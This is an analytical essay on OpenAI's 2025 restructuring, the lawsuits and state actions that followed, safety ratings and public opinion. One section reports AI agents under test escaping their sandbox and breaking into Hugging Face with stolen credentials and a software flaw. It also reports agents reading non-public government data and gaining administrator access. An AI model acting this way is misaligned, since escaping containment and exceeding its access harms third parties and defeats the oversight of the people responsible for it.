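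In the letter OpenAI accused its "most powerful detractors", Musk above all, of sponsoring a false narrative. It pursued this suspicion in its litigation with Musk. In the autumn of 2025, several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring said OpenAI had subpoenaed them for documents. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who works with Not For Private Gain, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena at home. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a way to find out whether Musk was behind the critics. A defendant may reasonably ask who is funding a campaign that runs alongside a lawsuit. But a small charity has to pay a lawyer to answer even a reasonable subpoena, as others considering signing a letter could see.

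### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Jennings raised safety as well as financial concerns during the review. In a 2025 letter to OpenAI's board, described in Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they cited reports linking chatbots to recent suicides and told the company to "amplify safety". On 27 October OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California (California Attorney General, 2025). On 28 October Jennings issued a statement of no objection on similar terms, and the restructuring closed. In OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor wrote that the company had made several changes because of the discussions and was better for them.

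The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint and remove every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue new shares with a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. It must give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker rights for those shares, but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop either one.

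Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain fears that they could use this against directors who take the mission too seriously. At the opening shareholdings it would be difficult. The Foundation had 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need two-thirds of all shares out of the 74% they held between them, or

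66.7 / 74 ≈ 90%

of everyone else's votes. They could not get there without Microsoft. The Foundation's protection will weaken as the company issues new shares and its 26% shrinks.

**Putting the mission first on safety.** In its May letter, OpenAI had said only that the PBC's directors would balance the mission against other interests, as Delaware law requires. Under the October terms, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is the clearest improvement on what OpenAI had offered. They still balance the mission against other interests on everything else. The strict rule covers a decision to hold back a model that could help somebody build a weapon, but probably not a decision about prices or lobbying. It's less clear how the rule applies to how much computing power safety researchers get, which the Superalignment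 team and OpenAI's management had disagreed about.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who runs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The board resolution of 15 September 2024 that fully defines the committee's powers is not public.

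OpenAI also agreed to regular meetings with Bonta's office, yearly public reports on its progress towards the mission, and a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board. The board itself decides which directors count as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training from the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers on putting the mission ahead of private interests. OpenAI made a vaguer promise about young users, saying it will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

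The table compares the three structures, drawing on the memorandum and on the campaigners' analysis of the earlier two.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit, as general partner | The PBC | The PBC, whose directors the nonprofit appoints |
| Mission against profit | Mission first in everything | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
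| Nonprofit's power to stop a release | Yes, through its control of the company | None beyond a shareholder's vote | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee |
| Limit on investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares, cap not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% (reported), plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion (reported), or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
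| AGI | For the nonprofit to govern, outside Microsoft's licence | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit; Microsoft's access includes AGI |
| Charter | The partnership's first duty | Not mentioned | PBC must publish it as the principles it will use |
| Attorneys general | Supervise the charity that runs the company | Supervise a charity with a minority stake | Supervise the charity, with added notice, meetings and reports |

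Not For Private Gain judged the outcome much better than the December plan but worse than the 2019 structure, which seems right. Its campaigners were saddest about the terms on AGI. OpenAI had created the for-profit company in 2019 to fund AGI that a charity would govern. Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified, according to Fortune (2025).

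The nonprofit's control also suits OpenAI's management. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid that OpenAI's lawyers called a sham. That month, according to a Financial Times report cited by the campaigners, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. A board that nobody can buy out can put safety first or protect the executives it works with, depending on its directors.

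### What the charity gave up

The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the caps and got a fixed share of the company. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let *P* be the total that OpenAI pays out to its owners over time, and *C* the most that the capped investors and employees could ever have received. Under the old structure the nonprofit's main claim was to whatever exceeded *C*. Under the new one it gets 26% of *P*. Ignoring its small earlier stake and the warrant, the two are equal when

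*P* − *C* = 0.26 × *P*, so *P* = *C* / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × *C*

OpenAI has never published *C*, the cap on what its other owners could receive. Suppose it was $1 trillion (an invented figure). If OpenAI's owners receive $1 trillion in total, the old structure would have given the charity nothing, and the new one gives it $260 billion. If they receive $5 trillion, the old structure would have given it $4 trillion, and the new one gives it $1.3 trillion. The new structure leaves the charity better off in most ordinary futures but much worse off in the extraordinary one the founders designed the cap for.

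The warrant makes up some of this, but outsiders can't tell how much. It entitles the Foundation to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. OpenAI says that with the warrant the Foundation is positioned to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the charity's directors, including those who review safety, a reason to prefer speed. The incentive is real but fairly weak for any single decision, because a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, and delaying one model by a few months would hardly affect that.

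### Musk sues too late

Musk's lawsuit was the only challenge to reach a jury. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman and others had taken his donations on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity, and had then enriched themselves. In May 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed some claims but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims proceed. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman be removed from its board.

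On 18 May 2026 the jury found that the statute of limitations barred Musk's claims. The time limit for suing generally starts when a person knew, or should have known, of the harm. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, almost five years before Musk first sued, and its leaders say he had discussed a for-profit entity with them in 2017.

The verdict is a real defeat for Musk, because someone who knew what was happening and waited has a weaker claim to have been deceived. But it doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises to its donors. OpenAI's lawyers had told Bonta in 2025 that the litigation would settle whether Musk's donations had created an enforceable charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the stated purpose. The verdict left that question open because it found that he sued too late. It also doesn't bind the attorneys general, who weren't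 parties to the case and have their own powers over charities.

The trial also gave OpenAI's critics new evidence. On 6 May, during the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit his deal with the company.

### Board seats, the word "safely" and the Foundation's money

In October 2026, a year after the deal, critics assessed it on a website called *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). They don't give their name at the top, but they are very probably EyesOnOpenAI, because they refer to a letter "we" wrote to Bonta in May 2026. Overall, they judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on governance but not the intent.

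Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board; the exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. The Foundation's board is supposed to appoint, supervise and, if necessary, dismiss the PBC's directors, so these nine are responsible for overseeing themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, two senior figures from banking and finance, to both boards.

Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second director of this kind. He is an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release. His appointment came amid an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, so the critics suspect a public relations move, and the timing does look reactive. But the appointment also met a request Not For Private Gain had made in 2025 for a new director with expertise in AI safety.

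In an oddly worded passage of California's memorandum, OpenAI promised that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, that might have required one of the directors of October 2025 to give up a seat on the PBC's board, reducing the overlap between the boards. Delaware's version requires only two directors who aren't on the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it. Even the critics accept that OpenAI met the requirement.

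They also point to business dealings that the two boards are supposed to police. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Such links are common in Silicon Valley and don't prove that anyone got a favour, but they matter because the board judges its own members' independence.

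The charge that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission" is weaker than it sounds. A Business Standard article by a scholar of nonprofits noted that the mission statement in OpenAI's 2024 tax return, released in November 2025, no longer included the word "safely", and described this as a significant shift. But the Charter's statement of the mission never contained the word. The legally important version is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to leave that version unchanged. The change shows what OpenAI chose to emphasise on a public form, but it did not loosen the directors' duties, which on safety had just become stricter than ordinary company law requires.

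The critics also overstate the memorandum when they write that it obliges the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly. The Foundation can demand staff and services from the PBC without charge, and if there is a dispute, the Foundation's own board decides what it reasonably needs. Whether the committee gets full-time experts is therefore up to directors, most of whom serve both the Foundation and the PBC. Not For Private Gain had listed this as something to watch, and argued that part-time directors couldn't oversee a company of thousands without such help.

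The Foundation has no shortage of wealth. Its OpenAI holdings, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, had grown by the end of 2025 to the $167 billion that the New York Times reported on 1 December 2026. The $41 million it gave away that year comes to

$41 million / $167 billion ≈ 0.025%

of that. US law makes most private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but it exempts public charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit. The comparison is a little unfair for 2025, since the Foundation held its new shares for only two months of the year and can't easily sell them. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", the work of protecting society from AI's dangers. It gave no timetable when it announced this.

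### The Hugging Face breach

The new structure faced its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in what it believed was an isolated environment. AI agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to California's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident". *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

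The Safety and Security Committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was of little use here because the agents escaped during testing. But the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", so it could have asked, long before July, how OpenAI isolated its test agents and who was watching them. If OpenAI's own staff missed the attack while it was happening, part-time directors could not have stopped it that week, so the committee should be judged on what it had examined beforehand. In its public replies to the lawsuit that followed, OpenAI listed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards, but no action by the committee.

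The critics also say that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the breach, but even the disputed Financial Times report placed that change after the attack.

State officials moved quickly. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, one of the fifteen, then issued a subpoena, and its attorney general, Steve Marshall, accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Neither Alabama nor Pennsylvania had negotiated the restructuring. On 14 October, the Federal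 Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

California took the most action. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena in October, and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported. A year earlier, the state had relied on the Foundation, a charity, to keep the company safe.

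Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, an activity that endangers a whole community. He wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither claim depends on the 2025 memorandum, although that agreement names the same court for disputes. Consumer law may be easier to use because it provides for penalties and doesn't require Bonta to prove that a charity's directors neglected their duties.

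In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these may not have been attacks on anyone, and a company that reports its failures will have a higher count than one that hides them. But some were serious. The state alleges that OpenAI's models read non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

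OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The FTC's demand to Anthropic gives his claim some support. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). After the breach, OpenAI had slowed model development and written to California's governor supporting stricter state rules, including independent audits.

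At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and vulnerable adults. The vague promise that Bonta and Jennings accepted in 2025 concerned the same subject. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving them. California's complaint gives only the state's account of what happened, which no court had ruled on when Bonta filed it.

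## How far OpenAI's reputation trailed its conduct

Measuring reputation lag requires matching each change in OpenAI's conduct with the first reaction to that change. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, seven years and eight months after the company began taking investors' money, but that interval doesn't measure the lag because the state sued over events of 2026.

### Five changes and their dates

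A reaction here means the first formal challenge from outside OpenAI's staff, such as a lawsuit, an official letter or a review by an attorney general. Formal challenges are signed and dated, while opinion can shift for years without anyone noticing. Delays are counted from calendar month to calendar month, so each could be off by nearly a month.

| Change in conduct | When it happened | When outsiders could have known | First formal challenge | Disclosure delay | Response delay | Reputation lag |
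|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit arm | March 2019 | March 2019 | February 2024 (Musk sues) | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| Microsoft's veto over mergers | June 2019 | April 2026 | None | 82 | Still running | Over 82 |
| Threat to leavers' vested equity | April 2023 | May 2024 | July 2024 (five senators write) | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Refusals of computing power to the Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2024 (five senators write) | 10 | 2 | 12 |
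| Plan to end the nonprofit's control | September 2024 | September 2024 | October 2024 (Delaware opens a review) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the starting dates are judgments. Dating the for-profit arm from the decision in late 2017 would add about 15 months to the disclosure delay. The date of the veto depends on Dario Amodei's account. In April 2023, Altman signed the papers that let OpenAI take back equity, but Jacob Hilton, who left early that year, signed his exit agreement to protect his equity, so the 13-month delay is probably a minimum. One of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team was short of computing power from the start, which would date the shortage to July 2023. Five others said it got worse after the board crisis, and counting from that November would cut the disclosure delay from ten months to six.

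The plan to end the nonprofit's control is even harder to date. Reuters reported it in late September 2024, three months before OpenAI published its own version, and nobody outside the company knows when its leaders settled on it. One could also argue that the nonprofit lost control in November 2023, when its directors failed to keep Altman out. Delaware would then have taken 11 months to respond instead of one.

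The length of the lag depends even more on which audience is measured. TechCrunch's reporter questioned the for-profit arm on the day OpenAI announced it, so for that reporter there was no lag. Musk took almost five years, but he is an unusual person to measure by, because he had helped found OpenAI and was by then running a competitor.

The jury that found Musk had sued too late also had to consider when outsiders could have known, because the time limit for suing runs from roughly that date. The jurors put the date far enough before February 2024 that the limit had passed, so they treated much of the 59 months as Musk's own delay. But Musk was a former co-chair who had discussed a for-profit entity with OpenAI's leaders in 2017, while an ordinary donor had only the announcement to go on. The verdict also doesn't apply to the merger veto, since nobody could have sued in 2019 over a contract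 term that the public first read about in 2026.

Secrecy accounts for most of the lag on the promises closest to safety. It makes up 10 of the 12 months for the computing power promise and 13 of the 15 for the exit agreements. Once former employees had spoken and documents were public, senators wrote to Altman in about two months, which is quick for Congress. By contrast, the whole delay over the profit arm came after OpenAI had published the arm's terms in outline.

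These figures probably understate the delays, because the table can include only changes that have come to light, and the delay for any change still undisclosed is growing. A table made in March 2026 could not have included the veto, and its average disclosure delay would have been just under six months. With the veto, the average is 21 months.

### What the experts' grades show

The dates of challenges show when somebody objected, but they are poor evidence of what an audience thinks between objections. Repeated grades are better evidence, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the longest series of them that covers OpenAI. Seven outside experts review the evidence on each company and grade it from A to F in six areas against an absolute standard, and the institute averages the results. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Its evidence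 ends on 3 June, so the panel graded OpenAI before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025 and C+ in December 2025, then fell to C, with 2.28 points, in 2026. Anthropic got the highest 2026 grade, a C+ with 2.66 points. The experts' grades for OpenAI therefore rose during 2025, the year it tried to end the nonprofit's control.

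OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3 points, by 0.02. If one of the seven panellists had graded it one letter higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.14, enough to keep the C+. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose staff member Nathan Calvin received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody can tell whether this connection affected the result.

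The grades also reward openness, so a company that publishes more test results and policies can rise without becoming any safer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the institute was pleased that five companies had answered its questionnaire for the first time. In summer 2026 OpenAI led the field in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. Its lowest grade, like Anthropic's, was a D+ for existential safety. The panel wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks, and to assess new models before its own staff use them widely.

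*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French nonprofit SaferAI, scores only the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. In July 2025 TIME reported that SaferAI had put OpenAI at 33%, just behind Anthropic. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low marks.

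Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may not do what it has written down. This matters for OpenAI because the complaint in 2024 was that the company had promised computing power in writing and then refused requests for it. A score based on documents would not have changed when McGrew turned down the team's requests. The institute's panel would have had a better chance of noticing, but only after Kahn's sources and Leike had talked.

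Neither set of grades singles out OpenAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the summer index as a story about the whole industry. The institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Safety researchers once saw OpenAI as a laboratory with a special mission, and now see it as one of three ordinary leaders in a weak field.

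### What the public thinks

Every year, Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. OpenAI first appeared in 2024, at No. 68 with a score of 71.8, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). Microsoft, its largest investor, was No. 18. Two years later OpenAI was again No. 68, according to Axios (2026), while Anthropic was No. 15.

For its 2026 ranking, Harris asked 6,226 people in December 2025 to name the companies with the best and worst reputations. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, another 18,523 people rated three companies each, giving each company about 325 ratings (Axios, 2026). Harris also revised its formula for 2026, though it says the change moved scores by only 0.1 points on average. The 2024 survey took place at the start of that year, so the resignations, the exit agreements and the fight over the nonprofit all came between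 the two rankings, yet OpenAI's place did not change.

A stable rank can hide movement in opposite directions. In 2024 Republicans scored OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did. By 2026 the gap was 12 points. Suppose that about 110 of the 325 raters came from each party, and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (both are assumptions). The standard error of the gap would be

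20 × √(2/110) ≈ 2.7 points

A one-point gap would then be indistinguishable from no gap, but a 12-point gap would very rarely arise by chance. But the split doesn't seem to reflect views on safety. The gap has also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, and Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI has reassured Republicans. Anthropic, which had clashed with his administration, has a gap of only one point.

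Polls about Altman vary so much that the wording must matter. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults from 21 to 23 April, found that 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably, while 31% did not know who he was. From 2 to 4 May, the polling firm co/efficient questioned 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives his net rating in that poll as −51, compared with −10 in Verasight's, or −22 among Verasight respondents who expressed a view. Registered voters may know more about Altman, or a different list of answers may have led more people to give an opinion. Veleonis sells reputation advice to companies, which is a reason to treat its most dramatic figure with care.

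Its more useful finding is that 59% of those voters either trusted none of eight technology companies to develop AI responsibly or weren't sure which they trusted most. Google led with 10%. Most people had no favourite, and there is little sign that OpenAI had earlier held a clear lead with them as the safe choice that it could have lost. In 2024, the public trusted OpenAI more than companies known for social media but less than Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024).

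*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey published on 13 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Of the more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 surveyed, 69% did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. The figure was 70% for Musk and 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, and most respondents distrusted all nine executives on the list, so Altman's result does not seem to be a reaction to the breach.

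Public opinion of the technology has not closely followed OpenAI's conduct. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. The share answering "good" rose from 35% in June 2023 to 48% in July 2025, then fell to 39% in March 2026, when another 39% answered "bad". The highest of these results came after the resignations and after OpenAI had tried to end the nonprofit's control. People also continue to use the product. In August 2026, 33.7% of Americans who had recently used generative AI preferred ChatGPT, almost twice Gemini's 18.2%, according to YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026).

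### Who changed their minds

Language researchers' opinion of OpenAI changed little, because many had distrusted the company since the GPT-2 announcement. The opinion of people who work on AI safety changed most. Some had sat on OpenAI's board or worked in its safety teams, and by 2025 former employees were asking a federal court to consider their arguments against the company. Reporters grew more critical after the 2024 resignations, and by 2026 many were writing about Altman's honesty.

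Officials were divided over OpenAI. Some senators praised Altman's mission in 2023, but others later sent a letter demanding answers, and state attorneys general went from supervising the charity to investigating the company. The federal government kept buying from OpenAI, and in June 2025, a year after the senators' letter, the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was one of several companies that reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

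A contract is weak evidence of trust in a company's caution. A ministry buys an AI system because it works and there are few alternatives, and it can write its own safeguards into the terms. There are signs that the US government no longer relies on OpenAI's word about the dangers of its models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had made a similar demand of Anthropic, so officials were worried about a class of models rather than OpenAI's character in particular.

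Investors hardly reacted to safety concerns themselves. They pressed for Altman's return in 2023 and kept buying shares at higher prices. They worried about the nonprofit because it had power over their money.

### How OpenAI described itself

As these judgments shifted, OpenAI's own public writing moved in the opposite direction. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dated from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped words into 75 concepts, counting "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to find clusters of related phrases, and read every article and paper that contained a form of the word "ethics".

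| Mentions in OpenAI's web articles | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI never talked much about ethics on its website, so its language there did not shift from ethics to safety. Some form of the word "ethics" appears in only 16 of the 424 articles, and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announced a new compliance chief whose last job title at Uber included the word. It was more common in research papers, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors. The vocabulary seems to have come from academic partners.

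The volume of OpenAI's safety talk rose sixfold from 2022 to 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024. That same year, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and, by Kokotajlo's estimate, lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers. An outsider who judged the company by its website would have thought it more devoted to safety in 2024 than ever.

Wilfley and colleagues count mentions without adjusting for how much OpenAI published, so the sharp rise may partly reflect the extra pages that come with more product launches. That can't explain, though, why mentions of "safety" grew more than tenfold from 2022 to 2024 while mentions of "alignment" fell. Some mentions are also part of names, such as the Safety and Security Committee. The researchers conclude that OpenAI engaged in "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for show. Word counts can't establish this, because they would look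 the same for a company that did a great deal of safety work and wrote about all of it. Wilfley and colleagues call for research that compares companies' statements with their technical practice.

### Why a good name lasts and bad news weighs more

Part of the lag needs no theory of bias. Someone with good reasons to trust a company should not give up on it after one critical article. Take a reader who is 90% sure that a laboratory keeps its safety promises, which is odds of 9 to 1. Mildly bad stories come out, each twice as likely if the laboratory breaks its promises as if it keeps them (the figures are invented). Each story halves the odds:

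9 → 4.5 → 2.25 → 1.13 → 0.56

The reader's confidence falls from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53% and then 36%, so it takes four mild stories before she thinks the laboratory is more likely untrustworthy than not. A single signed document that is 20 times likelier to exist in a dishonest company cuts her odds from 9 to 0.45, which lowers her confidence from 90% to 31% at once. The Vox documents of May 2024 were evidence of that kind, and the 2020 profile of OpenAI was one of the mild stories.

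Good news repairs a reputation slowly because careless laboratories can usually produce it almost as easily as careful ones. If 95% of careful laboratories and 90% of careless ones would publish a reassuring blog post, each post multiplies the odds that a laboratory is careful by only 1.056. Undoing the damage from the one document would take 56 posts, even if each counted as independent evidence.

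Psychologists have found the same asymmetry in how people react to news. Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, asked 103 students how each of 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power station near their homes. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. The only good event that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Slovic also argued that distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds. His subjects were students responding to hypothetical events, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real companies, but later research also suggests that bad information has more effect than good.

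Mishina, Block and Mannor (2012), in *The Path Dependence of Organizational Reputation*, separate a company's reputation for capability from its reputation for character. They argue that one great success convinces people that a company is capable, even if it later fails at other things, while one dishonest act convinces them that its character is bad. A reputation for capability therefore tends to outlast one for good character. OpenAI fits this pattern fairly well. Users still prefer ChatGPT and the Pentagon still buys from OpenAI, but far more Americans dislike the company's chief executive than like him. The Harris ranking combines trust and character with business prospects in a single score, which may be one reason OpenAI's place held steady.

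### Decoding Intentions

In October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, board member Helen Toner published an analysis of why the company's safety signals weren't getting through. *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible. It sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. Some tie the sender's hands, because backing out of a public commitment would be embarrassing or worse. Others are sunk costs, borne at the start, such as building a testing facility. The cost can also be spread over time, as with continuing inspections, or borne at the start and recovered later if the sender follows through.

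By this scheme, the Charter loosely tied OpenAI's hands, and the pledge of computing power was a promise to be kept in instalments. Such a promise is credible only if somebody can check whether each instalment is delivered. OpenAI published no schedule or total for its pledge, so outsiders could not tell when it missed one.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's case study examined the System Card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. They thought researchers had received the card well, but that it had failed as a wider signal of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and set off a race among rivals to release their own products. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, at a commercial cost, until a comparable product was already on the market.

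Toner was in an awkward position when she co-wrote the paper because she was criticising a company she helped to govern, and Sutskever remembered it mainly for its praise of Anthropic. The paper's argument also overlooks differences between audiences. The launch of ChatGPT hurt OpenAI with people who were watching for a race, and for them it overshadowed the System Card. But ChatGPT also led senators to invite Altman in May 2023, and his request for regulation impressed them more than anything in the card. Anthropic's restraint could only impress people who knew how much it had given up, and senators had no way to know that.

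### Three explanations for the lag

Audiences responded quickly to news with a named victim or a broken rule and very little to facts about corporate structure, so slowness alone doesn't explain the delays. Delaware took about two weeks to open a review after the press reported the plan to end nonprofit control, and senators took about two months to respond to the exit agreements. Slowness does explain the response to the profit arm, and why nobody at the 2023 hearing used Hao's profile or asked why Amodei had left. Those facts were public, but no one had turned them into an accusation.

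If OpenAI's reputation lagged because the facts were hidden, it should have caught up faster once they came out, and it did for the computing power and the exit agreements. The exit agreements also helped hide other facts. Secrecy best explains the lag over the safety promises. It does not explain the lag over the profit arm, because OpenAI described the cap and voting rules in its own announcement, although the merger veto and the later growth of the cap were not public. A well-informed sceptic in 2020 could have known that the incentives had changed, but not that OpenAI had reportedly signed away part of its freedom to honour the Charter.

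The explanation most favourable to OpenAI, and to those who trusted it, is that its conduct got worse only around 2023, so it deserved its good reputation until then and the lag was about a year. There is good evidence for this. The staged release of GPT-2 took months of work that a cynical company would have skipped. OpenAI made the computing pledge seven weeks after Altman's Senate hearing, so the senators could not have overlooked its breach at the time. The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo also dates from 2023.

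But the veto dates from 2019, if Amodei is right, and the departures that led to Anthropic date from 2020. Evidence about 2023 is also unusually plentiful because Altman's firing drew reporters and lawyers to that year, and earlier years may look cleaner partly because fewer people have investigated them. OpenAI's obligations to investors changed publicly in 2019. Its documented failures to keep promises about safety research cluster in 2023 and 2024, and most of them stayed hidden for about a year. Hidden facts therefore explain more of the lag in its reputation for safety than people's slowness to react to public ones. That slowness explains why so few people had looked for trouble earlier, even though the incentives were already visible in the 2019 structure.

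### Whether the standing can recover

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause the development of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute found the statements heavily conditioned, since they would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither company offered to pause first, and they did not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A company that never intended to pause could have made the same statement without giving anything up.

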